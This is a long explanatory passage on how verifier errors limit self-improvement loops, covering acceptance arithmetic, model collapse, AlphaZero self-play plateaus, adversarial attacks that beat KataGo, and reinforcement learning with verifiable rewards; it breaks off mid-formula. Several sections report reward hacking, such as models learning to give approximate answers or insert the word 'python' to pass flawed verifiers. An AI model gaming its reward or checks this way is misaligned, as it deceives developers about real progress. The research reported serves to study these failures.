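Both views assume that a system can improve by making many proposals and keeping the good ones. How much it gains depends on how often its verifier passes bad proposals (false positives) and rejects good ones (false negatives). When good proposals are rare, most of the changes the system keeps can be worthless, even if its verifier seems accurate.

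### The share of accepted changes that help

Suppose that 1 proposal in 100 helps, and that the check passes 90% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, 90 of the 100 good ones pass, and so do 495 of the 9,900 bad ones. The loop therefore accepts 585 changes, and only 15% of them help. If a second check had the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would pass 81 of the 90 good changes and about 25 of the 495 bad ones. About 77% of the accepted changes would then help.

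Making more proposals does not raise this share. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for the probability that a system submits a right answer if it attempts a task *N* times and submits one of the accepted attempts at random. The probability is (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ), where *a* is the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* is the probability that it is accepted. As *N* grows, this approaches *a*/*s*, which in the example is 0.009/0.0585, or 15% again. Real systems also have similar limits. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a small Llama model eventually produced at least one right answer to 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43% of them.

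The 77% figure is optimistic because checks tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judge models. If half of the bad changes that passed the first check also passed the second, the share in the example would be only 25%.

The share also falls as a loop uses up the easy improvements and helpful proposals become rarer, even if the verifier stays the same. If only 1 proposal in 1,000 helps, two fully independent checks give a share of 24% instead of 77%. The verifier may also get worse. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that automatic grading passed more faulty solutions on harder problem sets, and that sampling more solutions did not fix this.

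### The break-even share

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose that a real improvement is worth *g* and that accepting a false one costs *h*. If a share *r* of the accepted changes is real, the average accepted change is worth *rg* − (1 − *r*)*h*. This is positive only if

*r* > *h*/(*g* + *h*).

If a false improvement does as much harm as a real one does good, at least half of the accepted changes must be real for the loop to break even. In that case, the loop gets worse with one check and improves with two independent checks. To break even with a single check, it would need one that passes at most 0.9% of bad proposals. But if a real improvement does nine times as much good as a false one does harm, only 10% of accepted changes need to be real, and the original check is good enough.

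The harm *h* from a worthless change is low when the change damages nothing and is easy to undo. It is high when the change damages something the check does not measure, or when later work builds on it. Developers who can easily reverse mistakes can therefore manage with a less accurate verifier. When mistakes are hard to reverse, more search may do harm. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied models that keep writing programs until one passes its tests. With a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10. Given enough attempts, a model that cannot solve a problem will probably write a wrong program that passes.

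### Selection on noise

Many checks return a score with some random error, so a loop that keeps the highest-scoring variant partly selects for luck. If 100 variants are equally good and their scores follow a normal distribution, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 1,000 variants, it will be about 3.2.

For example, suppose that every variant has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly. The standard deviation of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The best of 100 variants will appear to be 4 points better than the rest, but this lead will vanish on new questions. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) cites a real prompt optimizer whose accuracy was 5 to 20 points higher on the questions it had trained on than on new ones.

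Hamm and Zhang also prove that a loop can avoid this trap by testing each change on questions that have not influenced the proposals, and accepting the change only if the measured gain exceeds a margin larger than the possible error. With high probability, every accepted change then truly raises the average. This method requires more testing and accepts fewer changes. With *N* fresh questions, the measured gain is within √(2 ln(2/*δ*)/*N*) of the true gain with probability at least 1 − *δ*. Under this worst-case bound, measuring a gain to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 74,000 questions. Real tests often need fewer, but verifying a small improvement can still take substantial resources even when each question takes very few.

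A rising average can also hide losses. Hamm and Zhang let a language model edit its own prompts using small test samples. In 13 of 30 runs, performance on one type of task at some point fell far below its earlier level while the average rose. Comparing performance on each type of task with its starting level prevented this in all 30 runs. In theory, comparing it only with the current version's performance is not enough, because small losses that each pass the check add up.

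### The generation–verification gap

A model without an outside verifier can still grade its own answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures the possible benefit as the generation–verification gap, the accuracy of the answers the verifier keeps minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the paper's example, a model answers a word problem five times and is right three times, an accuracy of 60%. It accepts three of its answers, two of which are right. The accepted answers are therefore 66.7% accurate, and the gap is 6.7 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement, here 40 points, which gives 17%.

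Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question, had a model grade every answer once, and used the answer key to measure how much the filtering helped. They used models that had only been pretrained, since later training might already include self-improvement. The table gives the accuracy of four Qwen-2 models, with the gap in brackets.

| Task | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
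|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 26.2% (+0.6) | 48.8% (+2.8) | 76.4% (+2.0) | 81.7% (+2.1) |
| Trivia | 6.5% (−0.1) | 13.9% (0.0) | 29.1% (+0.8) | 41.5% (+0.3) |
| Small sudoku puzzles | 0.7% (−0.1) | 0.6% (0.0) | 2.1% (−0.1) | 8.8% (+17.0) |

In mathematics, the gap showed no clear trend with model size, but the relative gap grew from 1.6% for the smallest model to 14.3% for the largest. In several model families, the relative gap rose roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, though only for some grading methods. Models can gain almost nothing on trivia, probably because a model that does not know a fact cannot recognize it either. Only the largest model benefited in sudoku, so a task that a simple program can check easily may still be too hard for a language model to check.

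A stronger verifier produces larger gains. Accuracy on the school problems rose by 3.4 points when the 0.5-billion-parameter model filtered its own answers by a different grading method, and by 24.9 points when the 72-billion-parameter model filtered them. When the small model filtered the large model's answers, accuracy fell by 4.1 points. Combining grading methods also helped. According to the preprint version, *Mind the Gap* (2024), one 7-billion-parameter model had a gap of 7.5 points with its best single method and 9.1 points when an answer had to pass all three.

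Song and colleagues then trained models on their own filtered answers and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the size of the model. The models also produced a narrower range of answers, so a large batch of attempts became less likely to contain a correct one. This narrowing also occurred when a stronger but imperfect model was the verifier, but not when answers were checked against the true ones. On some questions, the trained model settled on a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. These models are several generations old, so we can infer little about current systems from the sizes of their gaps. The fall in the gap is more likely to occur in current systems too, because a model that only filters its own answers receives no new information.

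### Retraining on filtered output

A model that trains on its own unfiltered output tends to get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when filtering prevents it. In their model, a generator sorts data points into two classes and mislabels a fraction *e* of them. A verifier keeps a fraction *φ* of the correctly labeled points and a fraction *ψ* of the mislabeled ones, and a new classifier trains on what remains. With unlimited data, the new classifier is as good as possible if

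*e* < 1/(1 + *ψ*/*φ*),

and gets everything wrong if *e* is above this threshold. The condition means that correct labels must outnumber wrong ones after filtering, so it is the break-even rule with *g* = *h*. With the error rates of the earlier example, the threshold is 94.7%. Since 99% of the proposals are bad, retraining on the accepted ones would fail. Two independent checks raise the threshold to 99.7%, and it would succeed.

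The sudden jump from perfect to useless depends on unlimited data, a linear classifier and a verifier that judges each point independently. Feng and colleagues found a more gradual change in experiments. They trained a small transformer to compute eigenvalues, numbers that characterize a matrix. For 60% of matrices, at least one of its 50 leading candidate answers was accurate to within 1%, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate only 19% of the time, so it often failed to pick out the good answers it produced. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original, whereas perfect filtering nearly doubled the accuracy.

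They also found that a more capable model is not always a better verifier. Llama-3 wrote better news summaries than Llama-2, but when it selected Llama-2's summaries for training, the results were about as good as with random selection. The results were better when Llama-2 selected its own summaries.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied many rounds of a loop in which a model estimates the coefficients of a linear equation, generates data from its estimate, discards the points that the verifier rejects, and estimates again. With enough data in later rounds, the estimate converges to the center of the verifier's range of plausible values, which matches the true coefficients only if the verifier is unbiased.

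Suppose the true value is 100, the verifier's center is 103, and each round halves the distance to that center. A model that starts at 110 improves steadily, but its error never falls below 3. One that starts at 101 gets worse. One that starts at 94 moves to 98.5 and then 100.75, but afterwards drifts toward 103. The same verifier can therefore help a weak model, harm a good one, or help for two rounds and then do damage. Developers who watched only those first two rounds would conclude that the loop worked.

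Yi and colleagues saw early gains followed by a plateau in two more realistic tests. In one, they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that a verifier scored as most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits, the generator came close to the quality of one trained on all of those digits. With weaker verifiers, its quality plateaued early or declined. In the other test, a language model summarized news articles, and the filter had access to the human-written summaries. The gains still leveled off within 15 rounds, so a verifier's errors are not the only cause of the plateau.

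### Errors that a generator learns to exploit

So far, the verifier's error rates have stayed fixed. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes reinforcement learning with random errors, which depend only on whether an answer is right. In its model, the outcome depends on *J*, the rate at which the verifier passes right answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. If *J* is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear and errors only slow learning down, but if it is negative, wrong answers become dominant. The check in the earlier example has *J* = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, so it could train a model well even though only 15% of the changes it accepts are good.

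These results are compatible because the two loops use the verdicts differently. In reinforcement learning, right answers earn a reward more often than wrong ones over many attempts, so random errors average out. In a loop that permanently adopts each accepted change, the verifier checks each change only once, and a wrongly accepted change stays in the system unless somebody retests it.

Averaging does not help if the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately flawed verifiers. One verifier also accepted answers that were close to correct. By about step 50, the model had learned to give approximate answers, so the verifier was passing nearly every wrong answer and the model stopped improving. Another verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python".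 The model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

In the earlier example, if the check began passing 50% of bad proposals instead of 5%, the share of accepted changes that are helpful would fall from 15% to under 2%. At 90%, the check would be no better than choosing at random. An error rate that developers measure before training may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate during the loop.

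Even a generator that never learns can find a flaw in its verifier by chance. If 1 candidate in 10,000 exploits a bug that guarantees a top score, a search through 100 candidates has a 1% chance of finding one, and a search through 100,000 is almost certain to. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found a broader form of this problem, in which optimizing too hard against a model that imitates human preferences eventually lowers the quality the model is meant to measure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate how much optimization such a model can withstand to how much preference data it was trained on.

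Training does not make every verifier flaw worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined ordinary test suites that let some faulty programs through and found that training did not increase the share of faulty programs that passed. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

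### Proofs and their assumptions

The acceptance calculation and the break-even formula are plain arithmetic and hold for any loop whose error rates are known. The limits on automatic gates in *The Self-Improvement Problem* are also secure, and the main theorems have been formalized in Lean, a proof checker. But the theorems only rule out a gate that is right about every possible program. A gate that requires a proof of improvement never accepts a false improvement, though it misses infinitely many real ones. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction. If a gate relies on statistical classification, reducing the risk of harmful changes also limits how many useful ones it can accept, but verification can avoid this trade-off.

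This drift can occur without a malicious system or random error. Suppose a program solves 100 tasks correctly but too slowly for the benchmark's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task and breaks its solution to another that is still too slow. After 50 updates the score is 50, but the program can solve only 50 tasks instead of 100. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. The example shows that such drift is possible, but not that it is common.

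The results on retraining depend on stronger assumptions. Yi and colleagues assume that there is a single true answer and that the verifier never changes, and they acknowledge that a single true model may not exist for natural language. Their theorem does not cover a loop that also improves its verifier. Rad and colleagues assume that errors are random and that the model can already find a right answer some of the time. Gupta and Joshi note that no comparable theory exists for errors a model can learn to exploit, which are the errors most likely to ruin a long loop.

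Whether AI research has good enough checks therefore cannot be settled by theory, because the answer depends on error rates that nobody can derive in advance. A laboratory could estimate what share of accepted changes are real improvements by retesting a random sample of them in larger experiments. It would have to repeat this as the loop runs, since both the supply of good proposals and the verifier's error rates can change.

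## Self-play in board games and why it levels off

The rules of a board game determine the winner of every finished game instantly and with almost no computation, so nobody has to estimate a verifier's error rates. Board games are therefore a good test of whether cheap verification is enough for improvement to compound. In self-play, a system learns from games against copies of itself. In the most famous experiments, from 2017, self-play took programs from random moves to superhuman play within days, and then their progress slowed.

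### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned

AlphaGo Zero, a program by DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), taught itself Go, a game in which two players place stones to surround territory. It began with random moves and had no knowledge beyond the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A neural network takes a position as input and returns a probability for each move and an estimate *v* of the outcome, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
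2. A tree search, guided by the network, simulates 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It concentrates on moves that the network considers likely or that have led to good positions so far, but also tries neglected ones. Each move's share of the simulations becomes its new probability.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself, using the search to choose the moves for both sides. The rules then give the result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
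4. Training moves the network's probabilities closer to those of the search, and its estimate closer to the result. The next games use the updated network.

For each position, training reduces the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*ₐ ln *p*ₐ + *c*‖*θ*‖²,

where *p*ₐ and *π*ₐ are the probabilities that the network and the search give to move *a*, *θ* stands for the network's weights, and *c* is a small constant. The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalizes giving a low probability to moves that the search preferred. The third keeps the weights small to prevent overfitting. Suppose the search gives two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the network gave them 20% and 80%. The second term is then 1.05, and training can lower it to 0.67 by matching the search.

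The loop works because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to guess those moves directly, so the next search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves.

The researchers also guarded against choosing networks that won by luck. A new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far before it could generate training games. An equally good network would pass this test about 2% of the time. Training ran as a closed loop, without human intervention.

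Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, dropped the 55% test and updated a single network continually. It used almost the same settings for all three games but trained a separate network for each.

### Ratings and match results

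Researchers measure playing strength in Elo points. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games and reached a rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Master, which had also learned from human games, was rated 4,858.

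| Program | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100 | – | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89 | – | 11 |
| AlphaZero (Go) | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero (shogi) | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |

AlphaZero overtook Elmo, a champion shogi program, after less than two hours of training and the chess program Stockfish after four. But the rating curves of both AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero end in long tails with minimal improvement, as Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. In chess, part of the flattening comes from how strength is measured, because frequent draws between strong players compress the ratings.

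### Perfect play as a ceiling

The simplest reason for a plateau is that a program has nothing left to learn. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) tested this with Hex, a game where two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, sizes at which another program, MoHex, can play perfectly. Ratings rose along an S-shaped curve, and the best models matched MoHex on every board size. Matching it on the 9×9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics processor.

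Neumann and Gros obtained a similar result in Connect Four, where their largest networks came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. A plateau this close to perfect play shows that the self-play loop succeeded.

Self-play in Go levels off before it reaches perfect play. AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, so that version still had room to improve, and much weaker players have since found ways to beat superhuman Go programs.

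### Network size and the return to computation

Self-play can level off below perfect play because the network is too small. Neumann and Gros trained networks of many sizes on Connect Four and Pentago, a similar line-forming game. They converted Elo ratings into a strength *γ*, defined by Elo = 400 log₁₀ *γ*, and found that strength grew as about the 0.88th power of the number of parameters. A network should therefore score about 65% against an opponent with half as many parameters. Longer training helped networks of every size, but with diminishing returns, and their ratings converged to a limit. Self-play cannot raise this limit because it does not make the network larger.

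If the same law held for Go and chess, the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero networks were up to 100 times too small for the computation used to train them. Neumann and Gros caution that these games are much larger and the networks were of a different type.

AlphaGo Zero's ratings fit this explanation. Without search, its final network was rated 3,055, over 2,000 points below the full program. The search was still finding much better moves than the network could guess, so the loop had not run out of useful examples. But a larger network might not have closed the gap, since a single guess may be unable to replace a long search.

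Enlarging the network does not always get self-play past a plateau. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a small AlphaZero-style program reached 3,251 Elo with search and 1,658 without it after two and a half days on eight graphics processors. A larger network regained the strength of the smaller one it was grown from but did not surpass it in the time available.

Computation has diminishing returns even when nothing else limits the loop. In Hex, Jones found that ten times as much computation added about 500 Elo points. At that rate, a program running on a machine of constant speed would gain 500 points between day 1 and day 10, but would need until day 100 to gain the next 500. Plotted against days, its rating would appear to level off, although the program could keep improving until it played perfectly.

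Whether gains shrink, however, depends partly on the game and on the unit used to measure strength. Elo is a logarithmic scale. Neumann and Gros calculate that, on a non-logarithmic scale, Jones's results correspond to strength growing as computation to the power of 1.3, so each day would add slightly more strength than the last. In the two games they studied themselves, the exponent was 0.55, so each day would add less.

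A better sign of compounding would be an upward bend in the curve, with each tenfold increase in computation adding more Elo points than the one before. Neither study found this. At first, models barely improved on random play, but their ratings then rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of computation until they approached perfect play. This is good evidence that stronger players did not become more efficient learners. However, the line joins the best results from many runs with different network sizes, so it does not quite show the progress of a single loop.

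### Positions that self-play seldom reaches

Self-play teaches a program about the positions that occur in its own games, and most of these positions occur very rarely. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted positions in AlphaZero's games and found that the *n*th most common one appears with a frequency proportional to 1/*n*^*α*, where *α* is between about 0.8 and 1. If *α* is 1, the thousandth most common position appears a thousandth as often as the most common one.

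The networks in this study predicted outcomes best in common positions, even though these tend to come early in the game and are the hardest to analyze. Learning positions in order of frequency may also explain the diminishing returns to computation, because each further group of positions is rarer and takes more games to learn. When Neumann and Gros varied how randomly the program chose moves, the distribution of positions changed, and so did the benefit of larger networks. The simplest version of the theory predicts that the two should change in proportion, but they did not, so the explanation is incomplete.

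Uneven coverage of positions in the training data can also make a larger network play worse. In checkers and Oware, an African board game, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware programs with different training settings reached higher ratings, so the networks had not stopped improving because they played perfectly. Both games remove pieces until the board is almost empty, so many of the most common positions come from the end of the game. In Oware, the largest networks got better at these easy positions but lost what they had learned about openings, which matter more. Removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem.

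Developers can train a program on a wider range of positions by starting some games in the middle. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), AlphaZero needs so much computation partly because every game begins from the empty board. KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go programs, starts some of its games from positions it creates by playing random moves or altering earlier games.

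### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo had a serious weakness that years of self-play had not removed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won 97% of games against a version of KataGo with enough search to be clearly superhuman, but it lost to human amateurs.

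The adversary lets KataGo form a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helped only somewhat, and KataGo still lost 72% of games with ten million search steps per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

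The rules scored all these games correctly. The weakness persisted because self-play rarely if ever led to such positions, so training did not correct KataGo's misjudgment of them. The usual tests could not reveal it either, because a program can keep gaining rating points against its earlier versions, or against others trained in the same way, while all of them share the same weakness.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training, it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defenses more thoroughly:

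- **More training on such positions.** A new adversary won 56% of games against KataGo's network from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. Another found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defense.** The final network lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained against. A fresh adversary, with less than 5% of the network's training computation, won 81% of games when the network used 512 search steps per move, but only 4% at 4,096 steps.
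- **A different type of network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a program based on a transformer, in case the fault lay in the type of network that most Go programs use. An adversary won 78% of games against it.

The third result rules out one explanation. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause, because a program that always faces an equally strong opponent with the same habits gains little by exploring. But the nine rounds of training gave the network many examples of the attack, and it still failed against slight variations that a human would find no harder. So narrow coverage is only part of the problem, and the networks also generalize poorly from the examples they get.

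### A better player with the same way of learning

AlphaGo Zero used the same learning method throughout its 40 days of training. Each round helped the next, because better games gave the network better examples. But people had designed the network's architecture, the loss and the search procedure, and playing Go gave the program no way to change them.

Changes to this design brought large gains. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero's design with AlphaGo Lee's older one by training four networks on the same self-play games. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining two networks into one added about 600 more. KataGo's developers later made further changes, which, according to Wang and colleagues, made KataGo several orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier programs such as ELF OpenGo. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* likewise concludes that getting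 past its plateaus requires changes to the training recipe.

Self-play improved the player but left the learning method almost unchanged. AlphaGo Zero became one of the strongest Go players in history without getting any better at designing learning methods. Its network could not transfer its skill to another game either. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network AlphaZero has trained for chess cannot play Go well.

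Board games show that nearly perfect verification can be enough for superhuman skill but is not enough for compounding improvement. They do not show that compounding is impossible, because these programs had no way to redesign themselves. An AI system that does AI research can rewrite its training code, so its improvement does not have to level off where AlphaGo Zero's did.

Such a system would face a harder verification problem, however, because checking a change to how it learns can take much longer than checking what it produces. At 0.4 seconds a move, a game of Go is over within minutes, and the rules determine the winner. Testing a new learning method requires training a player with it, which took three days in AlphaGo Zero's shorter run. A smaller test may give an early answer, as the comparison of four networks did, but it may also mislead.

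The other causes of saturation apply to open-ended fields to different degrees. Few of these fields have a known equivalent of perfect play, so that limit matters less. Diminishing returns to computation probably matter just as much, since language models follow similar scaling laws. Narrow coverage is likely to be a bigger problem, because fields such as business and medicine have far more kinds of situations than Go and lack complete rules that a program could use to simulate them. Silver and Hassabis (2017) introduced the program in *AlphaGo Zero* and hoped to apply similar techniques to other "structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials.

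Games also provide an endless supply of suitable problems, because a program that plays itself always faces an opponent of equal strength. Outside games, something has to invent the problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that when one language model sets problems for another, the problem-setter tends to drift toward needlessly complicated ones that earn a high reward but teach the solver little.

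## Training language models on verifiable rewards

People have already written and solved many problems in mathematics and programming, so a language model can practice on these without inventing its own. A program compares the model's final answer with the answer key, or runs its code against tests, and the result becomes the reward. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the closest thing to self-play outside games. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models anything new, how soon the gains level off, and whether they extend to tasks that no program can score.

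### Rewards relative to a group

In the usual version, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores each of them. Training then raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it. The size of the adjustment depends on the advantage of answer *i*,

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*)/*s*,

where *r*ᵢ is its reward, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

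Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. If three of the four were right, each right answer would get only +0.58, so training reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rare. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, including tokens in mistaken steps that didn't make the final answer wrong.

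If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems for which a model most needs new ideas therefore provide no signal. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of producing at least one right answer in a group of 16.

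### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known early example is *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers started from a model that had only been pretrained and gave it no examples of worked reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the researchers used rules to reward it for correct results and for using the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%. The model also began to write much longer solutions in which it checked its work and tried alternatives.

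Each step used 32 questions, so the whole run required marking about 5.3 million answers. At one minute per answer, this would have taken one person about 44 years of full-time work.

Guo and colleagues avoided using another model to grade reasoning tasks because they had found such graders prone to reward hacking in long training runs. Automatic checks can also be too slow for this type of training. The team did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took too long, and the finished model was not much better at these tasks than its predecessor.

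### New ability or greater reliability

A rise from 16% to 78% could mean that the model learned to solve new problems, or that it now regularly solves problems it used to solve occasionally. If training only makes existing ability more reliable, the gains must end once the model solves all of these problems on the first attempt.

To separate the two, researchers use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. If each answer to a problem is right with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A benchmark's pass@*k* is the average over its problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each 2% of the time. Training raises the rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 then rises from 2% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

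Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with few attempts at a problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points when each had 128 attempts per problem. On one mathematics competition, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

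Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did widen the range of problems the model could solve. But the laboratory with the strongest model has no better one to copy, so distillation cannot sustain self-improvement at the frontier.

Two later studies support the view that training mostly improves reliability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, but the base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) notes that models may fail because they reach their token limit, so part of the gain from training comes from finishing within it. It counts a problem as newly solvable only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong, and such cases were rare.

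### Evidence of newly solvable problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. In ProRL, a 2025 experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarizes them as arguing that long training can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling.

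Falling totals can also hide such gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number within 256 attempts, so pass@256 fell. If this is typical, the loss comes partly from training too long on problems the model has already mastered, and developers could try to prevent that.

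Another reply is that pass@*k* counts lucky answers as successes, since a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) required the reasoning to be right as well and found that trained models then outperformed base models at every *k*. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read some of the solutions. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 very hard school problems that the base model had solved. These checks covered few problems, but luck cannot easily explain the results in programming, where a guess seldom passes a full set of tests.

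*KARL* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, reports that a trained model did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. This is a large practical gain, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model could not solve a problem. In the earlier study, many base models overtook their trained versions only when both were given many more attempts.

In the broadest recent comparison, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per test problem. Training usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming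 benchmark.

Cheng and colleagues also compared solution strategies on 240 questions. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from all 16 of the base model's answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster search. The base model might have found that search with more attempts. In a simplified mathematical model, Cheng and colleagues prove that shifting probability among existing strategies can raise or lower pass@*k*, so a higher pass@1024 does not prove that a model has learned a new strategy.

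The dispute has no clear resolution, partly because whether a model "cannot solve" a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's boundary as the problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. But with unlimited attempts, even a program typing random tokens would eventually write any proof. In practice, the important question is whether a model succeeds within a number of attempts that someone can afford to run.

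Making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can let it complete tasks it almost never completed before. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time without having learned any new kind of step. Further training can then reward those successes. This process still doesn't help with problems that require an idea the model never tries.

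### The compute curve and its ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how soon such training levels off. They used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. The share of right answers followed an S-shaped curve,

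*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ),

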